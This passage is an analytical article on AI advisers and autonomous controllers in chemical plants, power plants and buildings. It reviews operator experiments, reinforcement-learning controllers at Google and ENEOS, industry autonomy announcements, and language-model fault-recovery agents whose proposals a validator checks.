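In the first test scenario, the tank's automatic pressure control fails. The diagram detects this conflict between automatic mode and low flow and recommends a manual flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent proposes 5.6, which is within that range, so the operator sees 5.6 along with the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take. If the agent had proposed a value outside the range, such as 8, the operator would have seen the range in place of the agent's value.

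The single value is useful because the range is wide. Suppose the pressure in the earlier example, a tank with 10 cubic metres of gas, has fallen to 99,000 pascals. Ignoring evaporation, a nitrogen flow of 4 only replaces the liquid, so the pressure stays too low. A flow of 5.6 brings the pressure back to the safe range in about eight and a half minutes, and a flow of 7 does so in about four and a half. But unless the operator then cuts the flow, the pressure rises above the safe range three minutes later at 7, compared with five or six minutes later at 5.6.

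The check on the agent does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the diagnosis too. In the second scenario, the nitrogen source fails, and the adviser at first diagnoses a fault in the automatic control, as an operator might. After ten seconds it evaluates the readings again. The flow still does not match the set point, so the adviser changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup supply.

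The third scenario, the temperature fault in the heat recovery section, was harder to model because a diagram of the whole process would have been too large to build. Mietkiewicz and colleagues made a smaller one for this fault alone. It first recommends changing the cooling-water flow and, if that does not work, calling the supervisor. The designers therefore knew all three faults in advance, and the experiment that followed shows how people work with the adviser on faults it was built for.

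### The experiment at the simulated plant

In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups, each with one more kind of help than the group before. The volunteers had a mean age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering.

| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
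|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Every participant watched a five-minute video and trained for 30 to 45 minutes, then handled the three faults from easiest to hardest, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. Participants in group 4 could follow the advice, the procedures or both.

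The 2024 results of Mietkiewicz and colleagues appear to come from groups 3 and 4 of this experiment, although they call these groups 1 and 2. Their participants without advice had procedures on screen, and the headings of one results table use the numbers 3 and 4. The numbers of participants differ slightly between the papers, but both papers report the same experiment, so their results don't independently confirm each other. The group numbers below are those in the table above.

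Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the affected control to manual. Response time runs from the start of the fault until the main remedy, which is the final adjustment of the nitrogen flow in the first scenario and the change to the backup in the second. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05.

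| Mean time in seconds | Without advice (group 3) | With advice (group 4) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control: reaction | 276 | 107 | Below 0.01 |
| Failed pressure control: response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Failed nitrogen source: reaction | 267 | 63 | Below 0.01 |
| Failed nitrogen source: response | 361 | 155 | Below 0.01 |
| Failed temperature control: reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |

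Part of the large gains in the two tank scenarios probably comes from early warning. The adviser looked for conflicts between readings instead of waiting for one to cross an alarm limit, so participants in group 4 could receive a suggestion within about a minute of the fault. They also had fewer alarms in both scenarios, which suggests some fixed the problem before the usual alarms sounded. A fifth group, with an early fault alert but no recommended action, would have shown how much the recommendation itself adds. A plant that already has a good anomaly detector might gain less from the adviser than group 4 did.

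In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed outcomes as well as times for 87 participants from all four groups. Pressure recovered faster with advice in both tank scenarios. When the nitrogen source failed, the consequences were also milder with advice (*p* = 0.004), on a scale from a safe tank, through air leaking in and a shutdown, to the collapse of the tank. But the share of participants who failed the task did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 in any scenario. In the easiest scenario, almost everyone succeeded with or without advice, so advice could prevent very few failures.

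In the hardest scenario, the advice brought no significant gain in any measure of performance. Participants who had it acknowledged more alarms, which is not obviously an improvement. They also kept the temperature under control for less time, 680 seconds against 788 out of a maximum of 1,080, though the difference is not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). Amazu and colleagues call this measure "response time", but in this scenario they define it as survival time, so longer is better.

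Colouring the alarms by priority helped more with this fault. Group 2 failed less often than group 1 (*p* = 0.034) and kept control for longer (*p* = 0.002). The first result is weaker than it looks, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on this pair of groups, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made less difference. It shortened the response to the failed pressure control (*p* = 0.029) but had no significant effect on failures.

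Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the logs and used them to estimate each group's chance of success. For the failed pressure control, every estimate is 0.94 or higher. The estimates for the other two faults are as follows.

| Fault and model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen source, Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Nitrogen source, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
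| Temperature control, Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Temperature control, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

For the temperature fault, the Bayesian network ranks coloured alarms with paper procedures well above AI advice, which the paper presents as a notable finding, but the regression ranks AI advice first. Much of this disagreement may come from how the models treat the groups. The regression uses a single coefficient for the group, as if each step from group 1 to group 4 had the same effect, so it tends to show a steady rise or fall. The network treats the groups as separate categories and can show a peak in the middle. It is the better model for this question, but with about 22 people per group, the gap between 0.52 and 0.31 is only about five people. The safest reading is that coloured alarms helped in the alarm flood and that AI advice did not clearly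 add to that benefit.

### How participants used the advice

With advice, reaction times to the failed pressure control varied widely. The mean was 107 seconds and the standard deviation was 131, so some participants must have taken several minutes while many acted almost at once. Observers' notes reported in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) suggest why. Several participants did not notice the suggestion straight away, and others skipped essential steps in it and failed to solve the problem.

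Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the adviser only when they realised they had no time to read. Trying to follow both caused trouble because the adviser gave a short list of steps for the present situation, while the procedure also covered troubleshooting and checking. The two could therefore seem to conflict even when they agreed, and participants who saw a conflict tended to stop using the adviser. A plant could avoid some of this confusion by marking each recommended step in the written procedure, so that the operator has one list to follow.

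In the temperature fault scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them did so exclusively because other alarms kept arriving. The same alarms also draw attention away from a correct instruction in a suggestion box. This distraction and the narrower model behind the advice may partly explain why the advice helped so little. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the hardest fault always came last, but it would have affected all four groups.

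### Workload and awareness with advice

Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) state in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but their questionnaire results only weakly support this. The overall NASA-TLX index did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.59), and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration fell (*p* = 0.04). That is a benefit, but a participant can be less frustrated and still have to think just as hard. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower heart rate, for which one test gave *p* = 0.05 and another *p* = 0.09.

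Better evidence came a year later from *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed measurements from 41 participants and adjusted them for each person's baseline. During the critical alarms, pupils were 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres smaller in the group with advice (*p* = 0.003). Pupils widen with mental effort, so this points to a lower load. But they also respond to light, and the extra panel shown to the group with advice may have affected the result. After the same adjustment, the differences in pulse (*p* = 0.15) and skin conductance were not significant. Advice may well have made the task somewhat easier, but participants did not report a lower workload overall.

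The results on situation awareness also conflict. Participants rated themselves after each run on the SART questionnaire, and none of its ten items differed significantly between the groups. But the group with advice did significantly worse overall on the SPAM questions, which researchers asked during the run. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this group relied too much on the adviser, while participants who worked through a procedure took longer but understood more. This would fit the wider concern that people lose track of a process as machines take over more of it.

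Besides the difference in timing, the SPAM comparison is flawed because the groups seem, from the description of the experiment's design, to have answered different questions. For the first question, participants without advice had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while those with advice had to say what the adviser's message was about. The second question differed in a similar way. Only the third question, which asked what would change in the plant after the action and why, was the same for everyone.

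The group with advice scored significantly lower on the first and third questions but not on the second. The change of wording could explain the difference on the first question but not on the third. The result on the third question also matters most for safety, because an operator who enters 5.6 on the screen's recommendation, and cannot say what should happen next, is poorly prepared to notice that the nitrogen source has failed as well. However, the researchers who scored the answers almost certainly knew who had the adviser, so even this result needs to be replicated with scorers who don't know.

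### What the experiment leaves open

The participants were students, not control room operators. An experienced operator may know the steps for a failed pressure controller by heart and so save less time than a student who has to look them up. The experiment also cannot show whether experienced operators would follow good advice more intelligently or ignore it more often.

It also lasted about two hours per person, including training. Over months of use, an operator's trust in an adviser changes, and so does their own skill at diagnosis if the adviser's answer is always on the screen, but three runs can't show either change.

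The largest gap is that the published descriptions include no run in which the experimenters deliberately gave operators wrong advice and left it uncorrected. In the second and third scenarios, the adviser's first recommendation did not solve the problem, but the adviser then corrected itself. The faster reactions are therefore evidence only about advice that is right or soon corrected. If a diagnosis stayed wrong, acting on it just as quickly could do harm.

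Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the system for cases where time is too short for the usual procedures. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues go further and propose that operators should first rely on their own judgement and see the advice only if they ask for it. This would keep them involved in the diagnosis but give up some of the speed that was the system's clearest benefit. A compromise would be to show the fault alert at once but the recommended action only on request, unless the tank is only minutes from its limit. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also suggest a "what if" display that would show the predicted effect of an action before the operator takes it. The diagram already makes the necessary predictions, and the operator could then check the plant against them, for example by watching whether the pressure starts to rise as predicted.

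### Advice on running a plant efficiently

Operators can also use advice when nothing has gone wrong. In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described COMPAS, a system that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is producing 1-butene, a chemical raw material that the plant separates from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of energy. Because the feed keeps changing, plants like this often use extra steam to make the product purer than the customer needs, as a safety margin.

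A physical simulation can find a better operating point, but it may take hours, and by then the feed may have changed. The COMPAS team checked their simulation against real plant data, then ran it in advance for more than a million operating states. They trained models to reproduce its results in a fraction of a second. The models read current process data and show a recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision.

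Operators keep a plant within a narrow operating range, so its records contain few examples of the unusual conditions in which advice would be most valuable. Training models on simulated states instead of plant records solves this problem, but every error in the simulation carries over to the models. If the simulation underestimates how hard two hydrocarbons are to separate, the recommended steam flow will be too low, however many states the team has simulated.

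Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and CO₂ emissions fell by more than 8.8%. The team expects long-term savings of 9% to 18%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and steam use also depends on the feed and the condition of the equipment. Still, an effect of this size is plausible for a plant that has been running with a generous margin.

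COMPAS is an easier case for advice than the methanol tank. A poor recommendation wastes steam or produces some off-specification material, and product measurements can reveal the mistake. The operator usually has time to question the recommendation and may have information that the models lack, such as that a pump is due for maintenance that afternoon. The figures do not show how often operators used such knowledge to overrule the software, and if they rarely did, their approval added little to the result.

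### Advisers built on language models

A language model lets the operator ask questions in ordinary words. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant for a reactor test rig that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a case study, the assistant quoted sensor values correctly, calculated safety margins, and warned of readings that made no physical sense, such as a negative flow. The paper credits the plain-language interface with reducing cognitive load, but the case study cannot establish that because it examined the model's answers and did not measure how hard an operator has to think.

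*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes another assistant, already in use at two gas power plants, that helps staff investigate alarms and trips (automatic emergency shutdowns). A plant's control logic is a huge network of small blocks that compare, combine and time signals. Tracing this network backwards to find what could have caused a trip can take an engineer hours.

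The team's first attempt gave too much of this work to AI. A model that reads images extracted the network from a 6,979-page printout, but only about half the connections it reported and 36% of the equations were correct. The team then learned from control engineers that the design software could export the whole network as a table. Ordinary code now reads the table for one controller in under ten seconds.

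The second attempt had a language model plan its own search through the network, step by step. The final version allows only eight kinds of search. Fixed rules classify the question if they can; otherwise, the language model does. Ordinary code then matches the signal names, asks the user to choose if a name is ambiguous, and runs the search. The language model explains the result but cannot alter the diagram of connections shown beside its explanation.

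Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, with three runs of each, and used another language model to grade the answers. The fixed searches scored 94% for correctness and the self-planned ones 85%. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 12.7 seconds with fixed searches and at least 108.6 seconds with self-planned ones. Repeating a question with the fixed version always retrieved the same items, while the items retrieved by self-planned searches overlapped by only 61% on average. Both versions used a small model that runs on a single server, because the plants do not let their data leave the site. A larger model might plan better, but there is little to plan when the eight kinds of search are already known.

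A trip in October 2025 shows what the assistant contributes. The alarm meant that a compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of the compressor, was not where the controller had told it to be. When the team replayed the case, the assistant traced the alarm to this rule:

$$(A \lor D)\land \lnot B\land C$$

The alarm sounds if *B* is false, *C* is true and either *A* or *D* is true, where *A* is a deviation in the valve's position. This rule lists the possible causes of the trip but doesn't identify the actual one. A separate tool identified it by checking the plant's records, which showed that the valve had stayed near 97 when the command dropped from 100 to 40.

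The wording of the assistant's answer is less reliable than the rule. It describes the signal L14HS as a "high-speed condition" but lists TNK14HS2_SEL among "tank level and pressure indicators". At least one description looks like a guess based on the letters in the signal's name. Fu and Gabriel warn that the explanations can contain errors, so the diagram beside them matters. An engineer who knows the plant can ignore the bad description and follow the connections in the diagram, but a new operator may not know which part to ignore.

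The assistant can read plant data but cannot send commands, and it presents evidence without recommending an action. Fu and Gabriel do not report any change in how quickly operators respond, because site rules prevent the plants from sending out usage records. A trial could measure any change in response time with working crews on a simulator, as the formaldehyde experiment did with students, and include some explanations that are fluent but wrong.

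## Machine learning that acts on the plant without approval

Evonik's COMPAS calculates a better steam setting, which an operator then enters. A model predictive controller sends such settings straight to the controllers below it without approval, and refineries have allowed this since the 1970s. Controllers that learn by trial and error are newer, and a few have run real processes for years. Agents that use a language model to recover from faults are also newer, and researchers have tested them mostly in simulation.

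### From model predictive control to reinforcement learning

The operator can change a model predictive controller's targets or switch it off, but does not approve each move. Few engineers would dispute that the controller's performance is limited by the quality of its model. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company that sells an alternative, lists conditions that such controllers handle badly: liquids that vaporise quickly, large changes in the composition of the material, and changes to the machinery. When rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators may have to stop the automatic control and choose the settings themselves.

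The adviser at the simulated formaldehyde plant used reinforcement learning to suggest values, which the operator then entered. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state of the plant.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem for a controller that cools large buildings. In slightly simplified notation, it is

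$$\max_{\pi}\;E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max},\quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le c_{\max}$$

Here π is the policy and *t* counts time steps of five minutes. The reward *r<sub>t</sub>* is minus the energy the cooling plant uses in one step, so the highest total reward means the lowest energy use. The factor γ again reduces the weight of later rewards, and *T* is how far ahead the controller plans. *E*<sub>π</sub> is the average over everything that might happen, such as changes in the weather, while the plant follows the policy. The state *s<sub>t</sub>* consists of 50 measurements, and the action *a<sub>t</sub>* consists of 12 settings, including water temperatures and which machines to run. The function *c* gives a quantity that must stay within a limit, such as the highest water temperature between now and step *T<sub>c</sub>*.

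The software can guarantee the limits on actions because it chooses the actions. The limit on *c* concerns future measurements, so it holds only if the software predicts them correctly.

Model predictive control has a very similar objective, a sum over future steps within limits, and differs mainly in where its knowledge of the plant comes from. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because a detailed physical model of every building would be expensive to develop, check and maintain, whereas a learning controller can work from records of what happened after each action. But an engineer can tighten a limit in a model predictive controller by changing one number, while a policy that learned under the old limit may need retraining or a separate check on its output.

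The two methods can overlap. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data centre controller by Lazic and colleagues that used model predictive control to adjust fans and water valves, but learned its simple linear model through random, safe experiments on the cooling system itself.

Much depends on the reward. Suppose that a controller for a distillation column receives

$$r=-q-w\,e^2$$

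where *q* is the steam flow in tonnes an hour, *e* is the gap between the liquid level and its target in percentage points, and *w* sets how much the level matters. If leaving the level 10 points off target saves half a tonne of steam an hour, a *w* of 0.001 gives a penalty of only 0.1, and the policy learns to leave the level wrong. With a *w* of 0.01 the penalty is 1, and the policy learns to correct the level. Neither policy is malfunctioning, since each maximises the reward that the engineers wrote.

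When a controller for a chemical plant learns by trial and error, engineers let it make most of its errors in a simulator, where it can flood a column thousands of times without harming the real plant. They then compare its actions with plant records and connect it to the real valves only when they are satisfied with the results. This approach is limited because no simulator matches the plant exactly.

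*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the mismatch in two steps. The policy first learns on a physical model of a reactor, then continues to learn from the real process. It also works through an ordinary controller. If *f*(*y*) is the valve opening that the policy considers best for the measurements *y*, and *u* is the actual opening, the controller drives the difference

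$$c=u-f(y)$$

to zero. An engineer can tune and inspect this last step like any other feedback loop.

Other recent work also adds learning to familiar methods. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) keeps model predictive control and adds a learned estimate of long-run value that accounts for uncertainty in the estimate. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses learning to improve a written operating recipe, partly because people still operate or supervise most chemical processes and benefit from a strategy they can read. All three papers report tests on simulated reactors. The *GP–RL–MPC* tests also gave the controllers exact measurements and advance notice of every change in the target concentration, which a real plant would rarely provide.

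### Google's data centres and two commercial buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a machine learning system that at first only recommended cooling settings to data centre operators, who checked them and entered them by hand. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that the operators learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work.

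By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software discarded actions that broke a limit or whose effects it could not predict with confidence, then sent the best remaining actions to the data centre. The local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators set the boundaries, supervised the system and could switch from AI control back to the usual rules at any time.

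Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They attributed this to the growing amount of data, and expected further gains once Google widened the deliberately narrow range in which the software could act. But the baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the sites.

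Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane, later ran a better comparison at a university and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

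Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so a building with poorly tuned rules might save more. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the average savings might have been lower over a whole summer.

To choose an action, the controller generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the limits on actions. Several neural networks, which differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data, then predict the results of each. Their average prediction is μ, and the spread σ between them indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The controller keeps an action only if

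$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le c_{\max}$$

where α sets how cautious it is. It normally chooses the remaining action with the highest score, −μ<sub>E</sub> − ασ<sub>E</sub>, where *E* stands for energy.

Suppose α is 1 and the chilled water must stay at or below 7°C. An action with a predicted maximum of 6.8°C and a spread of 0.3 fails, because the sum is 7.1. Of two actions that pass, one is predicted to use 400 kilowatts with a spread of 30, and the other 410 with a spread of 5. Their scores are −430 and −415, so the controller picks the second. Occasionally it explores by adding the spread instead of subtracting it. The scores become −370 and −405, and the controller is more likely to try the first action and learn its actual effect. In an office building, a bad experiment usually wastes some electricity or makes a few rooms stuffy. Such experiments are much harder to justify in a chemical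 plant.

The team needed exploration because they had no accurate simulator and the buildings' records covered less than a year of rule-based control, in which many settings had hardly ever changed. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone. Such a network can predict accurately, but it cannot be used to choose settings because its predictions do not depend on them. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the predicted energy use changed by a sensible amount when the chillers' set point moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. They also came to prefer training data from days when the learned controller was in use, although each day supplied only about 300 examples.

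The building managers no longer had to think about individual settings, but they had to put their knowledge of the building into rules. They could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never had to list every such situation in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. At times the limits on actions contradicted each other and left the controller with no permissible action, so someone had to work out which limits were necessary. Over one trial, the learned controller kept within the limits on measurements about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

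### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials has owned it since taking over the business from JSR in 2022. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from Yokogawa, reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well, so it looked for a task that still kept operators busy.

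Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP for this purpose. At Yokkaichi it sets the two valves directly. It therefore has more direct control than a typical model predictive controller, whose set points pass through feedback loops that correct small errors.

The project began in August 2020, and the first long run came a year and a half later. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. Engineers then checked how the controller would have acted in past situations, including ones with problems, and whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions on live data. If an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team trained the controller further. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The team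 let the controller move the valves only after this period.

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. By Sakura's talk in 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years.

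This long record is good evidence that a learned controller can be reliable on a well-chosen task. The evidence on energy is weaker. Yokogawa reports 40% less steam than under manual control, but according to a footnote, that figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's. The announcements also include no comparison like the one Luo and colleagues made, with alternating days and similar conditions. A large saving is still believable, because a person adjusting the process every 15 minutes has good reason to leave a margin.

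The accounts differ on how well the controller handles changes to the plant. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study based on interviews with plant staff, says a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the model did change during the four years of operation. At the time of the interviews, the staff were working on another version, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%.

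The operators' remaining task is to monitor the column, so they are on the loop for these two valves. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the plant's alarms and safety systems remain active, and an operator can stop the controller and return to conventional control. During the 35-day run, several operators telephoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and the staff say they have learned from watching it. An operator who sees an unfamiliar move cannot tell from the valves alone whether it is clever or faulty, and has to judge it by its effect on the level and the product.

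### Plans for autonomous control rooms

More recent projects aim to cover more of the operator's job. In August 2025, Borouge (2025), a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, announced a plan to test AI-powered control room operations with Yokogawa at its Ruwais site. The software was meant to predict anomalies and help staff correct them sooner. The announcement contained no results.

Borouge completed a separate trial at Ruwais with the American company Honeywell. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the January announcement, says the trial took place in a live production environment. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell describes software agents that detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. It also expects the product to let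 each operator take responsibility for more of the plant and less experienced operators draw on veterans' knowledge.

The companies report a trial on a working site and say that, in several pilots, the software predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. The larger figures are estimates, including the January announcement's potential gains of up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Honeywell promised to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026, and Borouge planned further work to demonstrate what it can do.

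Neither announcement includes the length of the trial, which valves or set points the software changed, or how often it acted without approval. The lead time would be valuable if the predictions are usually right. It would roughly double the seven minutes available for a response on a small methanol tank. But the companies do not report how many predictions were false, and an agent that acts on a false prediction disturbs a plant that was running normally.

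In Honeywell's announcement, a Borouge executive calls this the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. By then, a learned controller had been running the Yokkaichi column for four years. The two claims are compatible only if Borouge means the work of a whole control room, and there is much less public evidence of AI doing that than of AI controlling two valves.

A similar product for buildings followed in October. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), Forge Cognition from Honeywell Technologies can simulate operating scenarios and coordinate actions across a building's existing systems by itself, and a pilot was under way at one of the chip company Nvidia's campuses. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that Honeywell's chief technology officer says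 humans will run it for now. What such a product can do is therefore a poor guide to how much authority its users give it.

### Language-model agents that recover from faults

The Yokkaichi controller makes the same kind of adjustment all year, but recovering from a fault can require a new route through the equipment or a lower production rate. Operators work out what to do from alarms, diagrams and procedures. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026, *From Detection to Action*) built a system in which a language model proposes the recovery and other software checks the proposal before it takes effect.

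The system draws on a knowledge graph, a network of facts about which pump serves which tank, what each operating state requires, and which limits apply. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the procedure as three equations. The first assembles the prompt, meaning the text that the language model receives:

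$$p_t=\Phi\big(x_t,\,f_t,\,R(K,x_t,f_t),\,h_t\big)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the plant at time *t* and *f<sub>t</sub>* describes the detected fault. *R* retrieves the relevant facts from the knowledge graph *K*, and *h<sub>t</sub>* contains the reasons for rejecting any earlier proposals. Φ puts all this into a prompt *p<sub>t</sub>*. The language model responds with a proposal, *a<sub>t</sub>*:

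$$a_t\sim P_\theta(a\mid p_t)\quad\text{for }a\text{ in }A$$

*P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the language model, with its learned parameters θ, gives the answer *a*, and *A* is the set of actions that the plant allows. The sign ~ means that the model draws its answer from a range of possible ones, so the same prompt can produce different proposals. Finally, a validator *V* checks the proposal:

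$$z_t=V(x_t,\,a_t,\,K,\,M)$$

*M* is either a set of rules about how the plant can move between states or a simulation of the plant. The system applies the action only if the verdict *z<sub>t</sub>* is "accept". Otherwise, it adds the reason for the rejection to *h<sub>t</sub>* and requests another action. If the system reaches the limit on attempts, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes control.

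Rules can quickly check whether a valve exists, whether the next operating state is reachable and whether the proposal switches on the right pumps. They cannot show how the plant will respond. For example, a reactor temperature of 70°C may be a valid set point but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can reveal this by starting from the plant's present state, applying the proposal and calculating what follows, but it takes longer, so the system has time for fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend that feedback to the model include which limit the proposal broke, by how much and with which piece of equipment, because a rejection alone gives the model little information for correcting the proposal.

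The language model never has the authority to act, as the tutorial says, but the complete system does act without a person's approval. In effect, the validator takes the place of the operator who approves actions at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the system's safety depends on how good the validator is.

### Results on two simulated plants

Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated plants, using two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The first plant was a mixing unit that fills three tanks and empties them in turn into a fourth. It has a main pump and a bypass pump, and the model chooses the next operating state and the equipment to switch on. The second was a stirred-tank reactor in which the main reaction gives off heat. Ordinary feedback controllers run the reactor, and the model changes their set points for temperature, level and feed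 flow. The team ran each model ten times on each fault.

| Plant and simulated fault | Successful runs, GPT-4.1-mini | Successful runs, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
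| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The paper reports that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing unit and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten are probably the fault-free runs the researchers did first, which would make the results for runs with a fault 50 out of 50 and 41 out of 50. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30. GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds per run on the mixing unit and 52 seconds on the reactor, while GPT-4o-mini took 41 and 43 seconds.

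Ten runs per fault are enough to expose a large weakness but not to establish reliability. A system that fails one time in four would still succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time. The difference between eight and nine successes with the fouled reactor is too small to show which model is better.

GPT-4o-mini had trouble with the weakened pump because it switched on more equipment than necessary. The correct response is to empty the tanks through the bypass pump. The model's planning step chose the right operating state, but the next step, which selected the equipment, often switched on the main pump as well. Of the model's 184 activations in this scenario, 71 were surplus. It never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, in this scenario or any other.

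Vyas and colleagues explain that the second step reinterpreted a fault that the planning step had already dealt with. They suggest restricting the second step to the equipment permitted for the chosen route. The knowledge graph already listed the equipment for each operating state, so ordinary code could have read that list instead, without using the model. Fu and Gabriel reached a similar design for their power plant assistant, where fixed searches worked better than searches that the language model planned.

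With the faulty sensor, the same model made its mistake at the planning stage. It repeatedly switched to the bypass even though the main route still worked, and the selection step then carried out the wrong plan without error.

A safe response to the stuck cooling valve has to account for the plant's reduced cooling capacity. Suppose the reaction gives off 100 kilowatts at full feed, but the valve now lets through only enough water to remove 60. Setting a lower temperature doesn't help, because the temperature controller responds by trying to open the stuck valve further. The feed has to fall to around 60% of its normal rate, which reduces production. GPT-4.1-mini found safe settings in all ten runs, usually after about two rejected proposals. GPT-4o-mini found them at the first attempt in four runs, but failed in all six runs that needed a correction.

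Those six runs count as failures because the language model did not solve the problem, but they need not have harmed the plant. The validator rejected the bad proposals, and after five rejections the fallback took over and could keep the reactor running. This is encouraging for the overall design. The runs also suggest that extra attempts help little when a model has misunderstood the situation, since it can keep proposing variations on the same mistake.

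### What the validator cannot catch

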